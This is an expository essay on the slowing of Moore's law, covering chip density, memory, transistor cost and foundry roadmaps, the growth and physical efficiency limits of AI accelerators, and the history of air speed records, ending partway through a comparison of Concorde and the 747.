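TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has reported shrinking gains in density. It advertised 1.8 times the logic density for its N5 process, which entered production in 2020, compared with the process before. (Logic means the transistors that calculate, as opposed to those that store data.) For N3E, about three years later, the gain over N5 was 1.6 times. Whole chips improve less than logic alone, and TSMC put their density gain at about 1.3 times for N3E over N5 and about 1.15 times for N2 over N3E in 2025.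 Together, these two gains increased whole-chip density by a factor of about 1.5 between 2020 and 2025, while Moore's pace would have required a factor of more than five.

Whole chips gain less because some parts hardly shrink. TSMC calculates their density for a standard mix of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the rest stays the same size, the new chip occupies

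$$\frac{0.5}{1.6} + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81$$

of the old area, a density gain of only 1.23. Even if the logic took up no space at all, the gain would be no more than twofold.

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is the main obstacle. An SRAM cell usually holds one bit in a loop of six transistors, which have to match closely for the cell to work reliably. Very small transistors differ more from one another, because a few stray atoms make up a larger share of each, so designers can't use the smallest ones. The SRAM cell in N3E was the same size as in N5. TSMC and Intel have both announced about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest processes, an increase of just under 20%, which over five years amounts to doubling about every 19 years. Faster processors need more memory close at hand, so SRAM is the part of the chip that designers most want to expand, but its cells are hardly shrinking.

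DRAM, a computer's main memory, slowed earlier. The capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled roughly every three years through the 1980s and into the 1990s, but since about 2010 density has taken a decade to double. Each bit is stored as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough to detect at the end of a long wire. A narrower capacitor must be deeper to hold enough charge, and engineers expect to need capacitors about 100 times as deep as they are wide. Manufacturers now plan to stack many layers of memory cells within a single chip, as they already do for flash storage. If that works, DRAM density could grow faster again, since it would no longer depend on narrower capacitors.

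### Cost per transistor

Moore's article of 1965 was about cost, and density lowers cost only if the price of silicon doesn't rise as quickly. Let the price of a processed wafer rise by a factor $w$ and the density by a factor $d$. The cost per transistor then changes by

$$\frac{w}{d}$$

When transistor density doubled in each generation, wafers could become much more expensive and the cost per transistor would still fall. In the 1990s, Moore thought his law would fail if the cost per unit area rose by more than 30%, according to the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*. After a 30% rise, the cost per transistor still falls by 35% if density doubles, but it increases by 8% if density grows by only 20%.

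TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the prices below come from press reports that it hasn't confirmed. The density gains are TSMC's figures for whole chips.

| Step | Reported wafer price | $w$ | $d$ | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3 | $16,000 to $20,000 | 1.25 | 1.3 | down 4% |
| N3 to N2, earlier reports | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.5 | 1.15 | up 30% |
| N3 to N2, later reports | 10–20% higher | 1.1–1.2 | 1.15 | between 4% down and 4% up |

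The later reports show a smaller price increase for N2 partly because N3 wafers had become more expensive. Whether transistors now cost more depends on which report is right, but the calculation does rule out the old pattern. For the cost per transistor to fall by 35% from N3 to N2, TSMC would have had to sell N2 wafers for about 25% less than N3 wafers.

Hutcheson's own example uses general inflation instead of wafer prices. Inflation of 4% a year adds up to 8.2% over two years. If density rises by only 7% in that time, the cost per transistor goes up by about 1%, even before counting the extra steps that a new process requires. Hutcheson had championed Moore's law for over 40 years and had earlier asked whether it was dead. By October 2025, in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025), he had concluded that it was, because the cost of a wafer was rising faster than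 density.

Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates a much larger increase. In his model of a large AI chip, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and about $11 on A16, a process due in 2027. He estimates that the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month has risen from about $16 billion to $28–30 billion, because factories can reuse less of their old equipment. That increase alone would not double the cost of a transistor. TSMC's density gains from N5 to A16 multiply to about 1.6, so the capital cost per transistor would be only about 8–16% higher. The rest of the increase has to come from other assumptions, such as how many very large chips are lost to defects. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures, and his range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars per billion transistors.

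Analysts also disagree about when transistor cost stopped falling. According to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, the improvement in cost had fallen short of Moore's prediction by 2012. Bajarin describes the cost as flat, with marginal improvement, for several generations, and as rising only from N2 and A16. These are mostly different events, because the cost can fall more slowly than Moore predicted for years before it stops falling. Inflation makes the date even harder to determine, since a price that stays constant in dollars is falling in real terms. The price TSMC's customers pay also includes its profit, which can rise even if manufacturing costs don't change.

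### The current roadmaps

The shared roadmap that the industry had used to coordinate its work ended during this slowdown. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, 19 companies could make the most advanced logic chips when the international roadmap began, but only four could by the time of its last edition, for 2015. Four direct competitors had little reason to share their plans. One of them, GlobalFoundries, has since stopped competing to make the most advanced chips. In the roadmap's successor, the forecast date for lines and spaces of 8 nanometres each has moved from 2028 to 2033.

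Forecasters today have to rely largely on what individual companies announce. TSMC's plans run to 2029, and Tom's Hardware gives these gains:

| New process | Compared with | Production | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | 1.07–1.10 (whole chip) |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 1.2 (whole chip), 1.23 (logic) |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06 (logic) |

From N2 in 2025 to A13 in 2029, logic density would grow by a factor of $1.23 \times 1.06 = 1.30$. At that rate it would double about every ten years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of four over those four years.

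TSMC is releasing manufacturing processes more often while improving each by less. It plans a new process every year for phones, whose makers accept small gains if they can reuse their designs, and every two years for AI chips. The A16 process has moved from 2026 to 2027. TSMC says the process will be ready on time and that customers set the date for volume production.

Much of the remaining progress resembles the "cleverness" that Moore saw running out in 1975. A16 frees space on the front of the chip by moving the power wires to the back, a change that designers can make only once and that doesn't make any line finer. TSMC also plans to avoid using the newest generation of lithography machines through 2029, and Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, cited their expense as a reason to welcome this. The machines can print finer lines, but for now TSMC has found cheaper ways to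 improve.

In a longer roadmap, imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the main chipmakers, foresees "0.3-nanometre" processes by 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). These names stopped referring to any actual dimension long ago. If they were real lengths, shrinking from 2 nanometres to 0.3 would multiply density by 44 in 13 years, or double it every 2.4 years, and Moore's law would be almost back on course. Going from "2 nanometres" to "1.4" (TSMC's N2 and A14) would also double density, but TSMC promises an increase of 20%. If each of the five and a half doublings implied by imec's names brought 20% instead, density would grow 2.7-fold by 2038, doubling about every nine years.

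That estimate could prove too low. Around the 0.7-nanometre generation, imec expects to adopt the CFET, a design that stacks the two types of transistor used in logic instead of placing them side by side. This could shrink logic much more in one step than recent generations have. It too is a gain that designers can make only once, although stacking more layers might eventually repeat it.

### Is Moore's law dead?

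People have been announcing the end of Moore's law for more than two decades. Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* reports that Moore said in 2006 that it would end in the 2020s, and that the MIT professor Charles Leiserson considered it over in 2016. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it dead, and Intel's chief executive contradicted him within days.

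Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards. He argued that buyers could no longer expect performance per dollar to double every year and a half. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* had made the opposite case in 2019. It argues that the law is about density, and that pessimists confuse it with clock speed or performance. It describes future ways to increase density, including channels made from materials a few atoms thick, stacked layers of transistors, and memory packaged closer to the processor.

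Both companies chose a measure that suited their business. TSMC sells density, while Nvidia sells chip designs, which matter more if customers can't get better performance just by waiting for smaller transistors. Each was largely right about its own measure at the time, but TSMC's position has since become harder to defend, even by its own measure. Density is still rising, but TSMC's roadmap implies about a fifth of the growth rate that a doubling every two years requires. TSMC also argued that density matters because a chip's cost is proportional to its area. That holds only while the price per unit area is stable, and Hutcheson gave up on the law because that price rose.

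### A forecast from 2021

A forecast published online in late 2021 disputed the view that chips had little room left to improve. Transistor density had doubled every two and a half years for fifty years, though experts had predicted many times that the trend would end. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's graphics chips in 2021.

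Four years later, the same writer checked the forecast. Density would have tripled on the old trend, but the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser, which the writer called "a stark lack of progress". The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2021 benchmark, Apple's M1, was above the trend line and chips made on N2 were not yet on sale. But N2 adds only about 15%, so most of the gap would remain.

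The writer most regretted underestimating the problem with SRAM. Main memory had done a little better than expected. The writer had assumed that DRAM was no longer improving, but its density kept doubling about once a decade. Several new kinds of memory that the writer had listed as possible replacements came to nothing, and the writer concluded that having ten candidate solutions had been worth less than it seemed. The prediction that came true most clearly was that companies could spend more money to buy far more chips if transistors stopped improving, which they did.

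A reader of the original forecast gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. By a rough estimate, they had improved 2.9-fold after four years. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, the same as the slower version of Koomey's law. At that rate, the improvement by 2028 would be somewhat less than tenfold.

The table sets out where each measure stands. "Flat" includes growth so slow that a doubling takes around 20 years or more.

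| Metric | Earlier pace | Bend | Recent pace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the year's largest processor | doubling every 2 years | none clear by 2021 | about the same | Continuing |
| Transistors on a typical processor | doubling every 2 years | gradual, date uncertain | doubling every 2.4 years or so | Slowed |
| Calculations per joule | doubling every 1.6 years | about 2000 | doubling every 2.6 years | Slowed |
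| Logic density | doubling every 2.5 years | after 2020 | doubling every 10 years (planned, to 2029) | Slowed |
| DRAM density | doubling every 1.5 years | by about 2010 | doubling every 10 years | Slowed |
| Single-thread performance | doubling every 1.7 years | 2003, then 2011 and 2015 | doubling every 20 years (2015 to about 2018) | Flat |
| SRAM density | rose with logic density | about 2020 | doubling every 19 years | Flat |
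| Clock speed | doubling every 2 years | 2003–2006 | doubling every 35 years or more | Flat |
| Cost per transistor | fell with each generation | slower from about 2012 | level, possibly rising | Flat |

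## Why do AI chips keep getting faster while transistors shrink more slowly?

The speed of AI chips has flattened much less than that of ordinary processors. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other companies first designed to draw images. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a GPU can divide nearly all of that work among its cores, so Amdahl's law hardly limits the speedup. Designers can therefore still make GPUs faster by adding transistors.

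### The record of Nvidia's GPUs

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT FutureTech collected the specifications of 102 GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each metric. They measured performance by the peak number of operations per second in Nvidia's documents, which real programs often don't reach. They tracked each number format separately. A 16-bit number takes up half the space of a 32-bit one and is less precise. AI tolerates the lower precision well, but much scientific computing needs 64 bits.

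| Metric | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit performance | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit performance, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit performance, GPUs with few | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
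| Power | 4.6% | 15 years |

The price and power figures cover the whole range of products, including many cards for a standard slot that supplies only about 300 watts. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, power rose from 171 to 1,100 watts, doubling every 8.5 years, and price doubled every 3.4 years. The 16-bit performance of these GPUs doubled every 1.32 years, almost as fast as Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s.

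The 18-year trend includes one large jump. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older ones. Nvidia added 16-bit units in 2016 and specialised matrix units in 2017, which together raised performance roughly tenfold. Growth was slower before and after this jump. From the C870 to the P100 of 2016, 32-bit performance rose from 0.35 to 10.6 trillion operations per second, doubling every 1.8 years. From the V100 of 2017 to the B300, 16-bit performance rose from 125 to 2,250 trillion, doubling every 1.9 years. A forecaster who extends the overall trend of doubling every 1.43 years is assuming that similar jumps will recur.

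### Huang's law

Nvidia has presented a much faster rate, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024, Huang compared the P100, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with that year's B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of at most 73% a year in any single format, so the change of format nearly doubles the apparent rate.

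Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros if at least two of every four numbers are zero, which many programs can't manage. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or seven doublings in eight years instead of ten. That is still faster than the long-run trend, because Huang's comparison starts just before the matrix units arrived.

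Del Sozzo and colleagues list the sources of progress but don't say how much each contributed. We can roughly break down Huang's thousandfold gain using Nvidia's transistor counts (15.3 billion for the P100 and 208 billion for the B200) and approximate chip areas. Moore made a similar breakdown for chips in 1975.

| Source of growth, 2016–2024 | Factor | Doublings | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | about 5 | 2.4 | one doubling per decade, on TSMC's plans |
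| Larger pieces of silicon | about 1.3 | 0.4 | almost none |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | 2 | 1.0 | more, at extra cost and power |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | about 10 | 3.3 | some, with diminishing returns |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | 2.0 | two doublings at the very most |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | little |
| All multiplied | about 1,050 | 10.0 | |

### Gains that designers can make only once

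Lower precision is the clearest case of a source of speed that is running out. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research group that tracks AI trends, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. From 4 bits, designers could halve the format only twice before reaching a single bit. Each halving also reduces accuracy, and programs need extra steps to limit the loss.

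Matrix units gave a larger gain. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia's first matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Separate cores would have to read 128 numbers for those multiplications. A matrix unit reads the 32 numbers in the two matrices, uses each four times, and needs only one instruction for the whole operation. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications but only $2n^2$ input numbers, so larger units save more reading. Nvidia has enlarged its units in later generations. But once reading and instructions make up a small share of the total work, reducing them further saves little.

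AMD's progress supports the idea that matrix units gave a largely one-time gain, since a company can't add them twice. In 2017, Nvidia's best GPU, which had matrix units, was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits. AMD caught up by adding its own in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

Nvidia has also freed chip space by cutting back functions that AI doesn't need. Its 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 of 2022. The B300 has so few 64-bit units that AMD's GPU of the same year is 63 times as fast in that format, and Nvidia has little 64-bit hardware left to remove. Nvidia presumably used the freed space for low-precision arithmetic. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, compared with the usual two times. But at 16 bits it is no faster than the B200.

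### Gains that cost more each time

Nvidia's B200 gets around the size limit on single chips by joining two large pieces of silicon into one GPU. Nvidia can add a third or fourth piece, but each one raises the manufacturing cost and power use.

So far, buyers have accepted both. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years cost about $3,000, while the GPU sold for $30,000. A buyer with those costs will pay for more power if the chip gets faster in proportion. Using more power becomes harder when a data centre can't get a larger electricity supply at any reasonable price.

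Memory has improved mainly through stacking. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the highest bandwidth of its datacenter GPUs more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. HBM bandwidth has since grown by 27% a year, about twice as fast as that of ordinary graphics memory.

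Arithmetic speed has grown even faster than memory bandwidth. The C870 could perform about 4.5 operations for each byte read from memory, while the B300 can perform about 290 at 16 bits. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves some arithmetic units idle. For example, a language model generating text for a single user reads almost all of its stored numbers for each word and performs only about two operations with each number, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Engineers call this the memory wall. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can use each number several times after reading it.

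The memory wall doesn't have to get worse every year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents, based on an index that accounts for memory and connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Most long-run studies measure peak performance, which doesn't reflect this improvement.

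### Performance per dollar and per watt

Estimates of how fast AI chips are improving differ widely. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis by Rahman, estimated that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, compared with 62% in the MIT study. Epoch's data covered a wider range of devices, including rarely used ones, and it counted the gains from matrix units separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues included those gains in their rate because matrix units and ordinary cores compete for the same space on the chip. Both methods are reasonable, but the 36% rate is closer to what designers achieved without matrix units, while the 62% rate is closer to the improvement that buyers of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs got.

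In the MIT study, 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year. The estimate uses launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and weights every GPU equally regardless of how many were sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues could find prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It covers 24 chips from several companies, weights them by what buyers spent on each, and adjusts for inflation. To compare number formats fairly, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same.

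The 49% rate is based on only 12 quarters, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, which is also 49% a year over nine years, but that period includes the introduction of matrix units.

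Profit margins affect these figures too. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes a large profit for Nvidia. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress. That could happen only once, since prices can't stay below cost for long.

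Energy efficiency has grown more slowly in most estimates. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch's November 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole systems grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. The MIT figure for the fastest GPU of each year is 55% a year at 16-bit precision, including the jump in 2016–2017.

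Recent progress at a fixed precision looks much slower. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its rated power, and the B300, released three years later, performs about 2.05 trillion, an improvement of 13% a year. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, and Nvidia designed the B300 mainly for 4-bit work, where it improved far more. Still, Nvidia's recent efficiency gains have depended heavily on a switch to lower-precision number formats that is nearly complete.

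### How much more efficient could these chips become?

Ho and colleagues estimated a limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The table gives their range for each quantity in an ideal chip that works with 4-bit numbers, along with the geometric midpoint.

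| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_S$, energy per transistor switch | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ J | $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$ J |
| $N_T$, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| $C_L$, capacitance per metre of wire | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ F | $6.3 \times 10^{-11}$ F |
| $L$, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| $N$, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
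| $V$, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The range for $Q_S$ is based on Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A transistor needs at least ten times as much to work reliably. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about $100\,k_BT$, or $4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, which is within Ho and colleagues' range.

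At the midpoints of their ranges, transistors and wires each use about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules per operation, which allows roughly $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical result of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$. This is lower because total energy use is high whenever either transistors or wires use a lot. The team assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is one sixteenth of that result, or $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

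The B200 has since come within about 130-fold, or seven doublings, of the efficiency limit. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit between about 2038 and 2043, though progress would probably slow before then. The gap is larger at 4 bits, about 370-fold for the B300, because today's chips gain less from shorter numbers than an ideal chip would.

The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses two standard deviations, a range of about 7 to 4,500 times.

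The 100-femtojoule floor in the previous section comes from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Ho and colleagues for it. But the estimate by Ho and colleagues works out at 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, about 30 times lower. The B300 already uses about 79 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at its peak speed, so 100 femtojoules can't be a floor for every number format.

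Ho and colleagues' limit is optimistic in one respect, because it mainly covers wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules today, as much energy as 1,500 16-bit operations would use at the limit. On the other hand, the limit applies only to conventional digital chips, which keep memory and logic apart and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, and chips that compute inside their memory could go beyond it.

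### What happens to the total when the parts run out

AI chip performance is a composite metric, the product of several factors. When factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add:

$$r = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

The total can therefore keep growing steadily while one factor after another levels off, as long as others speed up or new ones appear. But some factors have more room left to improve than others, and total growth slows when a large one levels off and nothing replaces it.

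Splitting Huang's law into its components shows how much this could matter. Suppose that over the next eight years density follows TSMC's plans, Nvidia doubles the silicon per GPU once more, and designers halve the number of bits per value twice more. Performance would then double 3.8 times, compared with ten times in the eight years to 2024. If 4 bits is the practical minimum, it would double only 1.8 times, or once every 4.4 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that recent rates will continue, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as lower precision and multi-die GPUs.

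This calculation leaves out further gains from matrix units and anything engineers haven't yet invented. A similar calculation in early 2016 might well have left out matrix units, which soon became one of the largest sources of growth. Adding up the known sources is therefore likely to give too low a forecast in a field with this much money and talent. Extending the past trend has the opposite problem, since it assumes that engineers will find new sources as large as the old ones, and as often.

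## How fast did aircraft speeds rise, and why did they stop?

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which sets the rules for aviation records, recognised the first air speed record in 1906, at 41 km/h. The record rose thirtyfold between October 1910 and May 1965, then levelled off.

### The official record

The table picks out five records and gives the continuous growth rate (the $r$ of the exponential formula) between each one and the next.

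| Date | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1910 | Blériot XI | 109.8 | | |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 709 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 1,323 | 3.0% | 23 years |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,331.5 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,529.6 | 0.5% | 135 years |

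From 1910 to 1965 as a whole, the rate was

$$r = \frac{\ln(3331.5/109.8)}{54.5} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3% a year. But the record never grew at that rate for long. It rose quickly, slowed for two decades and then rose faster than ever. Choosing the dividing dates with hindsight exaggerates the contrast a little, but no choice of dates would turn this into a steady exponential.

Because growth was uneven, extending past trends would have given some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. Extending the growth of 1910–1934 gives about 3,600 km/h for August 1955, 2.7 times the actual record. Extending the slower growth of 1934–1955 gives about 1,770 km/h for May 1965, when the YF-12A flew almost twice as fast. A forecaster in 1965 who averaged over all 55 years to avoid both errors would have predicted 6,700 km/h for July 1976, when the SR-71 reached about half that speed.

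If the 1965 trend had continued, aircraft would have reached about 28,000 km/h in 1999. At that speed, an object just above the atmosphere stays in orbit without wings. Above that speed, an aircraft would need its wings to pull it down to stay near the Earth, so anyone could have worked out in 1965 that the trend had to end within about 35 years. It ended almost immediately, at an eighth of orbital speed. The physical limit set a latest possible date for the plateau but was little help in predicting when it would happen.

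### A straight line with a jump in it

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to inform forecasts of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the same data. Its *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found one equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph (1,323 to 1,822 km/h). The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, so the 310 mph gain equalled about 19 years of progress.

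That figure depends on treating the earlier data as a straight line. On an exponential model, the record grew by 5.6% a year from 1910 to 1955, so a 38% jump equals just under six years of growth.

A straight line fits those years better than an exponential curve. A line from the 1910 record to the 1955 one passes within 7% of the 1934 record, whereas an exponential curve through the same endpoints is 41% too low. The record therefore rose by a roughly constant 27 km/h a year for its first 45 years. It looks exponential over the longer period mainly because of the following decade, when it rose by an average of 129 mph (208 km/h) a year, according to AI Impacts. Part of that average comes from the Delta 2's jump. After that flight, the record rose by about 103 mph (165 km/h) a year until 1965.

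The official list also omits some of the fastest flights, which partly explains the slow rise in the middle of the table. The FAI ratified no records during the Second World War, when a German rocket aircraft, the Messerschmitt Me 163, secretly reached 1,004 km/h in October 1941. No official record exceeded that until August 1947. Later in 1947, the American Bell X-1, another rocket aircraft, flew at 1,434 km/h, faster than the official record of 1955.

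### Which aircraft count?

The 1976 record belongs to crewed aircraft that take off under their own power with engines that burn oxygen from the air. Other vehicles have flown much faster:

| Vehicle | Year | Speed (km/h) | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | 1967 | 7,274 | rocket engine, dropped from a bomber |
| Space Shuttle *Columbia* | 1981 | 28,228 | spacecraft returning from orbit |
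| X-43A | 2004 | 10,870 | no crew, dropped from a bomber |
| HTV-2 | 2010 | 21,245 | no crew, no engine of its own in flight |

Whether the trend continued long after 1976 depends on which vehicles in this table are counted. From the SR-71 to the X-43A, the fastest air-breathing vehicle to fly freely, speed grew by 4% a year up to 2004. But the X-43A was a small test vehicle that could not be used for transport. A rocket had to accelerate it before its engine would work, and it flew under power for about ten seconds.

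If every vehicle that carries people is counted, top speeds rose faster than the aircraft trend but still levelled off. Yuri Gagarin reached orbital speed in 1961, 38 years before the aircraft trend would have reached it, and crews returning from the Moon in 1969 travelled at almost 40,000 km/h. No crew has gone much faster since. The X-15's speed is also still the highest for a crewed rocket aircraft other than the Shuttle. These classes of vehicle levelled off at very different speeds but within about a decade of one another, so something other than the limits of one type of engine may have stopped the rise.

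### Airliners

Passengers never travelled at anything like the record speed, and their own plateau began earlier. The table gives approximate cruise speeds.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruise speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet | 1952 | 740 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 900 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 900 |
| Concorde | 1976 (retired 2003) | 2,150 |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | 900 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 |
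| Airbus A320neo | 2016 | 830 |

Large airliners have cruised at about 85% of the speed of sound for more than half a century, and many smaller ones fly slightly slower. The only real exception was Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. In February 1996 it set the record for a passenger aircraft on a regular route, 2,010 km/h, but airlines put only 14 into service. When airlines retired them, the top speed available to airline passengers fell by more than half.

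### Propellers, jets and the speed of sound

Drag, the resistance of the air, is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_D$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_D$ a coefficient that depends mainly on the aircraft's shape. Power is drag times speed, so if nothing else changes, the power needed rises with the cube of the speed. The seaplane that set the 1934 record had an engine of 3,100 horsepower. Doubling its speed would have taken about 25,000.

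The propeller made matters worse. Its tips move forward with the aircraft and also around in a circle, so they approach the speed of sound long before the aircraft does. Take a propeller 3 metres across that turns 25 times a second. Its tips go round at 236 metres per second. On an aircraft flying at 900 km/h (250 metres per second), their total speed is

$$\sqrt{236^2 + 250^2} \approx 344 \text{ m/s}$$

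which is just above the speed of sound near the ground. Shock waves then form on the blades, and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power as drag and noise. Designers can postpone this with propellers that turn more slowly. The Tupolev Tu-114, a Soviet airliner with very large geared propellers, reached 877 km/h in 1960, but that is close to the practical limit.

A jet engine has no exposed blade tips, and its thrust doesn't fall off with speed as a propeller's does. At constant thrust, the power it delivers grows in proportion to the aircraft's speed. This is why jets took over the speed record in 1945.

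Jets then ran into a second obstacle, a steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. Below that speed, pressure waves travel ahead of an aircraft, and the air begins to move aside before the plane arrives. At the speed of sound (Mach 1, or about 1,060 km/h in the cold air where airliners fly), the waves can't get ahead. The air piles up into shock waves, which carry energy away, and the drag coefficient can double or triple. Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so parts of that flow become supersonic while the aircraft is still at about Mach 0.8. Airliners therefore cruise just below the speed where drag climbs steeply.

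Swept or very thin wings reduce the rise in the drag coefficient, and so does a fuselage that narrows where the wings join it. The coefficient falls again beyond Mach 1, so an aircraft with enough thrust to get past the peak can often go much faster. This is probably much of the reason the record jumped in 1956 and kept climbing so quickly. The FAI had also begun to accept records flown at high altitude, where the air is thinner, while earlier pilots had flown theirs close to the ground.

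### Concorde against the 747

A military jet can accept high drag for a few minutes. An airliner has to pay for it over thousands of kilometres, and the number that matters is the lift-to-drag ratio. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust needed is the weight divided by this ratio. If an engine burns $c$ tonnes of fuel per hour for each tonne of thrust, then

$$\text{fuel per km} = \frac{c}{v} \times \frac{\text{weight}}{\text{lift-to-drag ratio}}$$

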